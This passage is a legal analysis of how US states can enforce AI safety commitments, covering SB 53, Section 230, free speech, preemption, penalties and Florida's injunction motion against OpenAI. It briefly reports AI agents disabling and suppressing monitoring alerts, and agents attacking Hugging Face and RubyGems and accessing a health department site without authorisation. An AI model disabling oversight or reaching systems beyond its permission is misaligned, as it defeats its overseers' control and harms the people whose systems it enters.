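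That gap results partly from late changes to the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

A later disclosure fits the remaining category better. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the main dispute would be whether its conduct showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. California could also ask whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which must cover the risk of models getting around oversight. If OpenAI had not, the state could bring a claim without showing that anyone was injured.

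The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It also said it was continuing to monitor whether AI companies were complying with California laws.

### How a company can weaken its own framework

A company that writes its own framework also decides which commitments the state can penalise it for breaking. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has confirmed that its safeguards work. Another says that it "considers external expertise where appropriate". Both have described their approach to outside assessment, but if each releases a dangerous model without consulting anyone, California has a strong case against the first developer and a very weak one against the second.

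Legislators chose this approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say about it. The companies have much of the relevant expertise, and a fixed standard could soon be out of date. The paper also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions California still has to make. New York's requirement to describe the subjects "in detail" gives its attorney general a better argument that a vague framework does not comply.

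Developers can also change a framework after they publish it. Under both statutes, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and neither statute prohibits weakening the framework. As under the Seoul commitments, a company could therefore raise a threshold just before releasing a risky model and still comply.

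The timing could be more contentious if the company changed its threshold on 1 June, released the model on 5 June and published the new framework on 30 June. The company would say it had met the 30-day deadline. The state could answer that the company had to follow the published framework until it published another. The statutes do not directly resolve this. But the company must publish a report on the model no later than the model's release, including the steps it took to fulfil the framework. If it described the old framework as still in force, it would risk making a false statement.

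Changing a commitment does not excuse earlier breaches of it, and the company must be honest about its reason for the change. If a company says new research has made an old threshold unnecessary, but its emails show that it raised the threshold to meet a launch date, the state can sue over the explanation. The state could not sue merely because the new threshold was too high.

OpenAI's agreement with California provides a check that SB 53 lacks. If OpenAI raised its thresholds, the nonprofit's safety committee could still halt a model that met the new thresholds, though its members would decide whether to do so. OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's power to halt models.

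## Legal defences that can block or narrow a suit

A developer can sometimes defeat a state's suit without disputing the facts, by arguing that a federal statute or the Constitution protects it or that the court lacks jurisdiction over it. A judge can accept such an argument before hearing evidence. OpenAI and Character Technologies have raised most of these defences against private plaintiffs. The most useful rulings in suits brought by states come from cases against Meta and TikTok.

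### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, enacted in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. A service loses this protection if it helped make the content, because the statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it.

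A chatbot's answer looks like information that the developer provided. The user wrote the question and millions of people wrote the training data, but none of them wrote the answer. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, has said that a service is immune only if it did not help create the content, according to Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Section 230 "almost certainly" did not cover AI-generated content, but added that no court had settled the question.

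The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Investors who lost money after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. A federal judge in California refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers' instructions had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta." On the same day, he dismissed a similar case in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies word for word but not new text it writes. On that reading, OpenAI would have a better defence if ChatGPT repeated a forum post about extreme dieting than if it composed a diet plan for a teenager.

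Users' role in designing characters may help Character.AI defend against claims over a character's name or description, but the company's own model generates the replies.

Developers have been cautious about using Section 230 as a defence. Character Technologies had not raised it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known suit against the company, when Fortune reported on the case. Jonathan Blavin, one of the company's lawyers, has since co-written an article on recent rulings. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), the article explains that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 where an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content. OpenAI did list Section 230 among its defences in its November 2025 answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents.

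A developer may also be able to win on easier grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a libel claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's warnings meant that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact (Quinn Emanuel, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company has little reason to risk a ruling that could remove its protection if it can win without such a ruling.

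### What courts decided in the social media cases

Section 230 should be a stronger defence for Meta and TikTok than for OpenAI, because users supply the videos and posts on their platforms. States have still had considerable success against it. Kentucky sued TikTok in 2024 over features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, and over the company's statements about safety and screen-time tools. A state judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2026. According to the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the claims concerned TikTok's own conduct and did not depend on any particular video's content. The judge found support in a November 2025 decision by Nevada's supreme court, which had let similar claims against TikTok proceed.

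Massachusetts's highest court reached the same result in April 2026, unanimously allowing the state to pursue claims that Meta had designed Instagram to be addictive and had misled the public about the effects (EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026)). In August, a New Mexico trial court also found that Section 230 did not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features.

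Critics think these courts have read Section 230 too narrowly. Goldman, a law professor, argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts decision severely limits the statute's protection in that state, or perhaps eliminates it. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Meta in that case, argued that the state was really suing over the publication of other people's speech (Washington Legal Foundation's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026)). A New York appeals court came closer to the critics' view in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a private case, holding that Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms as editorial functions.

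The objection has some force when a feature is harmful only because of the content it shows. For example, an attorney general probably wouldn't worry about an endless feed of knitting patterns. The objection has less force against a chatbot, because the developer's model produced the words as well as the format. The social media rulings do not decide how far the objection applies to chatbots, but a court that accepts those rulings would have little reason to give OpenAI more protection than Meta.

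Losing a Section 230 argument early is expensive for a company. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta* that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. EFF objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that online services will now have to fight long cases that the statute was meant to end quickly. A developer denied immunity in a federal court covered by that ruling could not appeal immediately either, and might settle sooner as a result. State courts have their own rules on appeals, and the Massachusetts rules allowed Meta's appeal to go ahead.

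### Section 230 and broken promises

A promise comes from the company itself, so Section 230 usually does not help a company that broke one. The Yahoo case shows the difference. The appeals court used Section 230 to reject the woman's claim that Yahoo had been negligent in failing to remove the fake profiles, but allowed her claim that it had promised to remove them. (The Kentucky judge cited this case as support for suing over negligent design, which it is not. *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision by the same appeals court about a filter that displayed a driver's speed, is much better authority.)

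*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) is closer to a suit over a broken safety commitment. Yolo ran an anonymous messaging app and told users it would unmask and ban anyone who harassed others. The court allowed users who said Yolo had done neither to sue for misrepresentation. It did not allow them to sue over the app's anonymous design, because it thought that claim would hold Yolo responsible for the harassers' messages.

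A general assurance of safety is riskier to sue over than a specific promise. In September 2026, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a proposed class action against Google and dismissed it. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that they can amend their complaint. The fraud in that case came from other companies' apps, whereas "safe for teenagers" on OpenAI's website refers to OpenAI's own product. But a state suing over a marketplace of user-made chatbots would be safer pleading a specific promise, such as one to review each chatbot before publication.

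### Garcia and the First Amendment

The First Amendment prevents states from punishing protected speech, and a court order or damages award can count as punishment. If a chatbot's answers are speech, a state that sues because it considers them dangerous may be asking the court to regulate what a company can say.

Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The claims included one under the Florida consumer-protection statute that the state now uses against OpenAI. The company compared its characters to those in video games and cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," the company wrote in its motion, as quoted by Courthouse News.

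On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case against Character Technologies proceed. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the language model's output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why it qualified. But she also found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive that output, so it could raise the defence again later. The parties settled in January 2026, before a final ruling on the issue.

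The boy's mother had argued that words are speech only if a person means to communicate something by them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes her reliance on *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which an appeals court declined to recognise a talking cat's free-speech rights. Character Technologies answered that the comparison was misplaced. It has a point, since people trained its chatbot on billions of sentences and wrote guidelines on how it should answer.

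FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that Conway had departed from a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong. These arguments may well persuade an appeals court that the output is speech of some kind, since people use chatbots to write, argue and learn. The state would then need to argue instead that its claim does not depend on the ideas in the chatbot's answers.

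That reply is easier to make for some claims than for others. A claim about a missing age check concerns who can use the product. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify age. A state therefore has good authority for requiring age checks on sexual content, but the case does not establish that it can require them for homework help. A claim that ChatGPT is too agreeable is harder to separate from speech, because the remedy would be to make it disagree more often.

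OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment cannot protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of those suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

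An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), supports OpenAI. Two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. Florida can argue that a system that answers a particular user's questions about a crowded building is more like a chart.

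The social media cases also give states some help here. The Kentucky judge held that TikTok's free-speech defence did not justify dismissal, though evidence might later show that the state's claims intruded on editorial choices. In August 2026, a federal judge in California went further in *Meta v. Bonta*, a challenge to a state law restricting addictive feeds for minors. He found that the feeds were not the platforms' own expression and compared them to a mirror of users' interests. The companies have appealed.

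Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out a tension between the two defences. A company has a better claim to Section 230 protection if it says the content belongs to its users, but a better First Amendment claim if it says the content is its own expression. The law firm warns that features which generate new output may lose both protections. This could happen because a model that composes paragraphs is harder to compare to a mirror than a feed that sorts other people's videos, but it is not inevitable.

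### Advertising and political pledges

The First Amendment gives a developer little protection for false advertising because, under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), commercial speech must be truthful to be protected. If a subscription page falsely calls a chatbot "safe for teenagers," a state can sue over that claim without worrying much about whether the chatbot's answers are speech.

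A company has a stronger free-speech argument when the statement is a policy pledge. The signatories of the White House accord could argue that they were discussing how the country should govern AI, which is political speech even when the speaker sells AI. California's supreme court held that Nike's letters about its factories were commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on it, so courts in other states are free to disagree with California's.

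A state can sue for fraud even when the speech is of a kind that the First Amendment fully protects. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers who kept 85% of donations had allegedly misled donors about how much would reach a veterans' charity. The Supreme Court let the state's fraud claim proceed, although appeals for charity receive strong protection. But the Court said Illinois would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew their statements were false. If a court applied that standard to the accord, the state would lose much of the advantage of suing under a consumer-protection statute, which usually requires neither proof of knowledge nor clear and convincing evidence.

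A signatory could also rely on its right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to a deceptive publicity campaign that railways ran to influence legislation. Some courts have extended this protection beyond antitrust. The state's best response is to sue over what the company later told customers about the accord rather than what it told the president.

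The First Amendment defence is much weaker if the promise is enforceable in its own right. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised to keep a source's name secret and then printed it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from a claim of promissory estoppel, because they had imposed the restriction on themselves. For the same reason, a developer could not use free speech to escape its settlement with an attorney general.

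Statutes such as SB 53 raise a separate free-speech question because they require companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework on catastrophic risk similarly forces it to take a position on a disputed subject. California would reply that a risk threshold is a fact about the company's operations. The state won an early ruling on a related law in March 2026, when a judge refused to suspend a requirement that developers summarise their training data. The American Bazaar reports that xAI had challenged the requirement on free-speech grounds and because it feared having to reveal trade secrets.

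### The December 2025 executive order

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws, and agency rules can too if Congress has given the agency the necessary power. A president's policy preferences alone cannot override state law.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. He told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. The order directed the FTC to explain when state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs" conflict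 with the federal ban on deception.

None of these steps gives OpenAI a defence against Florida or Arizona. Like any other plaintiff, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could file a brief supporting a developer, but the state court would not have to agree. The funding threat may influence a governor or legislature more than an elected attorney general, who often belongs to a different party from the governor or the legislative majority. As for the FTC, a suit alleging that a company lied about its testing would not require any model to alter a truthful answer.

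Trump also asked for a federal bill to preempt state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding otherwise lawful child-safety protections. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, but would stop them from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of a model. If enacted, that limit could weaken Florida's claims about the university shooting without affecting its claims about advertising.

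As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed a general law displacing state AI regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law. Other bills would increase developers' exposure. One, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

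### Why consumer-protection law is harder to displace

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious targets for preemption because they apply only to AI developers. Bans on deception apply to businesses generally, so a federal bill that displaced them for AI alone would let developers mislead customers in ways that other businesses could not. Few members of Congress would want to defend that. A late compromise version of the 2025 moratorium exempted general laws on unfair or deceptive practices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

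Courts hesitate to find that Congress meant to displace state consumer-protection laws. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's consumer-protection statute, alleging that the company had falsely marketed cigarettes as "light". Federal law prohibited states from imposing their own requirements on cigarette advertising "based on smoking and health". The Supreme Court allowed the suit by five votes to four, because the smokers relied on a general duty not to deceive.

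Federal law can still override general state laws. When Congress deregulated airlines, it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" fares, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this ban stopped state attorneys general from using their consumer-protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements. A federal AI law with similarly broad wording could end many of the pending suits.

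A contract claim might survive even if Congress displaced both SB 53 and California's deception claims. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), frequent flyers sued the airline for devaluing credits they had already earned. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced their consumer-protection claim but not their breach-of-contract claim, because the airline had taken on its contractual obligations voluntarily. By that reasoning, California might still be able to enforce its memorandum with OpenAI. The reasoning would cover the White House accord only if the accord were a contract that a state could enforce, which it probably is not.

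Federal laws on other subjects can also block or narrow a suit. The *Bouck* plaintiffs defeated Meta's Section 230 defence in March but lost in June because a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims. That statute is aimed mainly at private class actions, so it should rarely stop an attorney general.

### Suing a company based in another state

A court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the defendant. If the company is based elsewhere, the state normally has to show that the company deliberately did business within its borders and that the claim is connected to that business. TikTok argued that Kentucky's courts lacked this power. The judge disagreed, citing the state's allegations that TikTok had agreements with hundreds of thousands of residents, collected their location data and sold advertising aimed at particular Kentucky counties.

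OpenAI would have difficulty making the same argument in Florida or Arizona, where residents have accounts and pay for subscriptions. Altman has a better argument, because Florida's courts generally do not count what executives do for their company as their personal contacts with the state. The courts make an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so Florida would need evidence that connects Altman himself to deceptive acts aimed at Floridians.

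Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle for a claim based only on the accord. The companies signed it in Washington, D.C., and made no special promise to residents of Idaho. Idaho could argue that the accord helped sell subscriptions there, but it would need evidence, such as an advertisement that mentioned the accord.

A state court with jurisdiction over a company still cannot use penalties to regulate its conduct nationwide. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had punished the carmaker for not telling buyers that cars had been repainted. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could protect its own consumers but could not impose penalties to change conduct that was lawful in other states. A state seeking a penalty for each misleading statement should therefore count only the statements that reached its own residents.

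The injunction Florida requested in September would also keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). That part could apply to Floridians alone, but the ban on building new models without independent guardrails would control what engineers do in California, for a product people use everywhere.

Florida's best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. But California had restricted only sales within its borders. Texas's request is much closer to that restriction than Florida's is, because it concerns the release of new models in Texas. California faces less risk from this defence because OpenAI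 is based there.

### Moving the case to federal court

Companies often prefer federal court to the courts of the attorney general's own state. They can move, or "remove", a case to federal court if it raises a federal question. They usually cannot do so merely because they are from another state, since a state is not legally a citizen of any state.

OpenAI removed Florida's case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The dispute over removal centred on the children's privacy count (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the count depended on COPPA, a federal law. Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

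In September 2026, the judge returned the case to state court. She held that using a federal law as the standard for a state claim did not give her jurisdiction, and that federal law had not completely taken over the subject, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The time in federal court delayed the case by a few months. OpenAI kept its other defences, because the ruling decided only which court should hear the case, not whether preemption defeats the claim.

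The law a state sues under can affect where the case is heard and whether the state can win an injunction. In an earlier case, Florida sued Meta directly under COPPA, and a federal judge ruled that such claims generally have to be filed where the defendant is located (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). Florida sued Snap under a state law that restricts minors' social media accounts. It failed to move the case back to state court and was denied a temporary injunction because the judge thought the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). A general consumer-protection statute avoids that constitutional problem because it does not single out social media or young people's access to speech.

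A contract claim based on the White House accord would be easier to remove to federal court, because the company could argue that federal law governs an agreement with the United States.

### Causation and fair notice

Developers dispute causation most strongly when a user has died or hurt someone else. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the Raine case, OpenAI blamed the boy's death on his misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

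Conway rejected a similar argument at an early stage of *Garcia*, finding it plausible that Character Technologies owed users a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable. One man's plans are harder to foresee than a general risk, so the state would want to show that his conversation with ChatGPT contained specific warning signs.

These arguments matter for Florida's negligence and product-liability counts, but much less for civil penalties under a consumer-protection statute, which usually do not require proof of injury. Damages for a broken commitment can be almost impossible to recover because the state must prove causation. If a developer never hired the auditor it promised and its model later broke into a hospital's network, the state would have to show that an auditor would have found the weakness, that the company would have fixed it in time, and that the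 fix would have stopped the attack. The state would not have to prove any of this to get an order requiring the developer to hire the auditor.

Finally, a company can argue that it lacked fair notice of what the law required. Due process requires that notice before a state imposes a penalty, and the terms "unfair" and "unconscionable" don't specify how often a chatbot may agree with a user. Wyndham raised this objection after hackers stole its guests' data, pointing out that the FTC had issued no rules on cybersecurity. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2015, holding that the company was entitled to notice that the statute could apply to its conduct, but not to a detailed list of required precautions. Hackers had already broken in more than once, which made it harder for Wyndham to claim surprise.

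An AI developer could distinguish that case, because computer security had established practices in 2008 and there is less agreement on how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager. The objection that the state gave no warning would be strongest against a penalty for a design choice that nobody had criticised at the time, and weak against a penalty for falsely claiming that tests had taken place. It would also be weak if the company broke a specific commitment it had worded itself, such as a promise to appoint an auditor by 31 December. The company could still object if the state read a precise technical standard into "robust internal controls" after something had gone wrong.

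## Penalties, court orders and the practical limits of enforcement

If a state wins its case, a judge can order several remedies under a typical consumer-protection statute. Civil penalties punish the company and usually go to the state. Restitution returns money to consumers, and disgorgement makes the company give up profits it earned from the violation. An injunction orders the company to do something or to stop doing something. In its case against OpenAI, Florida is seeking penalties, disgorgement, an injunction and damages, according to PPC Land (2026). The penalties could be very small or very large, because the maximum applies to each violation and Florida's statute does not define what counts as one.

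### Refunds and profits

Restitution is unlikely to be the largest part of a judgment against a chatbot company, because many users pay nothing. If 50,000 people in Florida paid $20 a month for a year after reading a false safety claim, full refunds would come to $12 million. The company would argue for less, since its customers got a year's use of a product that many found useful.

Disgorgement is instead based on what the company gained. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could generally recover only net profits, after legitimate expenses. State courts don't have to follow that decision when they apply their own statutes, but a developer would cite it. If the company spent more on computing than it earned, it could claim it had no profits to give up. A state might respond with a narrower calculation, such as the revenue from teenagers'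 accounts minus the cost of serving them.

### What counts as one violation

Suppose Florida proves that OpenAI wilfully published ten false statements about safety, that the statements stayed online for a year, and that one million people in the state used ChatGPT during that time. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
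|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 10 | $100,000 |
| Each day the statements were online | 365 | $3.65 million |
| Each user | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |
| Each statement, for each user | 10,000,000 | $100 billion |

OpenAI's conduct is the same in every row, but the sums range from barely enough to cover a few days of its legal fees to an amount that could threaten the company's survival.

Florida's penalty provision applies to anyone who wilfully uses an unlawful "method, act, or practice". OpenAI could argue that an advertising campaign is one practice, however many people see it. The state could answer that the company used the practice again each time it signed up another customer. In a deception case, a count of all users would be hard to defend because many of them will never have seen the ten statements. The company's logs might provide a better count, such as the number of people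 in Florida who opened the page with the statements. In an unfairness case over missing age checks, the natural count would be the number of children who gained access.

### How courts have counted

California's courts have approved several methods of counting violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state sued a company whose door-to-door encyclopedia sellers allegedly told several lies in each sales pitch. The California Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on the number of customers who heard the pitch, not the number of lies in it. *People v. Overstock.com* (2017) concerned misleading price comparisons on a shopping website. The trial judge set a daily penalty, and an appeals court upheld the total of about $6.8 million.

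*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) is more useful for a case about undisclosed risks. The company had left serious complications out of its marketing for pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge set a penalty of $1,250 for each communication, such as a brochure. An appeals court removed about $42 million in penalties for sales conversations, because the state had not proved what the sales staff told doctors, and upheld the remaining $302 million or so. An attorney general suing over what a chatbot told users could have the same problem without the chat logs.

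A court can also find millions of violations and impose a very small penalty for each. *Reader's Digest* broke an FTC order by mailing sweepstakes material that looked like cheques and bonds. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court agreed that each of 17,940,521 mailings was a separate violation. At the maximum of $10,000 each, the penalty could have been about $179 billion. The court upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing.

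The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta did the reverse in March 2026, accepting the maximum penalty per violation but reducing the count. The state had proposed 208,000 violations under each of two provisions of its consumer-protection statute, one for every teenager who used Meta's platforms each month, and said the figure came from Meta. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $2.08 billion. Quartz reports that the jury found 37,500 violations under each provision, which made the penalty $375 million. A juror told a local newspaper that 37,500 was the jury's estimate of how many teenagers in the state may have been affected.

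That verdict is probably the closest guide to how a jury might decide a case about ChatGPT, because it concerned safety claims about an online service that children use. It also shows how rough the counting can be. Meta said it would appeal, and an appeals court may want a better explanation for the number than a juror's estimate.

Oregon's demand for at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI makes more sense as a penalty. The state's maximum is $25,000 for each wilful violation, so 81,400 violations would reach that sum.

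### What limits a large penalty

Legislatures can cap total penalties. Until 2019, Colorado limited penalties to $500,000 for a related series of violations. It then removed the cap and raised the maximum for each violation from $2,000 to $20,000. Most statutes let the judge set the amount, up to the maximum, and judges normally consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was.

The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that ban to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), a case about free cigarettes, California's supreme court considered the company's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties under similar statutes and the company's ability to pay.

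OpenAI would have a strong objection to the $100 billion in the last row of the table, because the sum has little connection to any harm. It would find it harder to object to $375 million. It would also struggle to argue that it couldn't pay if investors value it at anything like the $1 trillion suggested in theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. A penalty under SB 53, capped at $1 million per violation, would be far less likely to raise the issue.

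Appeals courts have also often overturned large penalties when the state's legal theory was weak. Arkansas, one of the states now suing OpenAI, once won about $1.2 billion from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over its marketing of an antipsychotic drug. The judge had imposed $5,000 for each of 238,874 prescriptions under a Medicaid fraud law. In 2014 the state's supreme court reversed the judgment because the law did not cover the company's conduct. It also reversed a separate consumer-protection penalty of $11.4 million because the trial judge had let the jury see evidence that should have been excluded.

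### Florida's motion of 28 September 2026

Besides penalties for past conduct, Florida wants a court order controlling what OpenAI does next. On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after news that its case was returning to state court, the state filed a motion for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case is decided. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the motion is directed at both OpenAI and Sam Altman.

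Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). It also wants minors kept off ChatGPT. According to Stan, Florida also asked that OpenAI stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

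Much of the evidence is about AI agents. The motion cites the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also relies on a news report from two days earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

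Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it shows that it is substantially likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it has no adequate legal remedy such as damages, and that the order would serve the public interest. When a statute authorises a state agency to seek an injunction, the courts have often presumed irreparable harm. A judge can also excuse the state from posting the bond that a private plaintiff would need to cover the other side's losses if the order turned out to be wrong.

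The likelihood of success depends on which order the judge is considering. Evidence from Florida that ChatGPT probably isn't safe for teenagers would support an order to stop calling it safe, but wouldn't show that training the next model is unlawful. The public interest is also hard to assess. Banning only OpenAI from training its next model would leave competitors free to develop similar ones, and would delay any benefits the new model might bring.

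Florida used OpenAI's own statements to argue for the injunction. The defendants had publicly supported slowing down, and Florida wrote in its motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can, without contradicting itself, want limits on every developer and object to an order that binds only itself.

OpenAI had also recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It could argue that the pause makes an injunction unnecessary, and Florida could reply that OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes. In *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court held that voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct does not by itself end a case, but that the government must still show a real danger that the conduct will resume. OpenAI's stated intention to resume training once safeguards were in place would help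 Florida show that danger. The parties would then dispute whether the safeguards were good enough and who should decide.

OpenAI responded publicly that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and called for industry-wide policies, a call it repeated in October. As of early December 2026, the court is not known to have ruled on the motion.

### Can a consumer-protection court control development?

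A judge can clearly order a company to correct its advertising. An order controlling how the company trains an unreleased model is much harder to justify under a consumer-protection statute, because the company has not offered that model to consumers. Florida would need to connect the training to trade or commerce and show that the order would prevent the kind of violation the state has proved.

Orders can go somewhat beyond the original violation. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the FTC wide discretion over remedies, as long as they were reasonably related to the unlawful practices. Some FTC settlements have covered a company's development work. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, allegedly misled users about its use of facial recognition and the deletion of their photos. In 2021 it agreed to delete the models it had trained with their data.

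Florida's claim about children's data could support a similar order. If OpenAI unlawfully collected conversations from ten-year-olds and trained a model on them, a judge could reasonably stop it from using those conversations again. A false statement about teenagers' safety would be a much weaker basis for banning all new models, including one that OpenAI might sell only to businesses.

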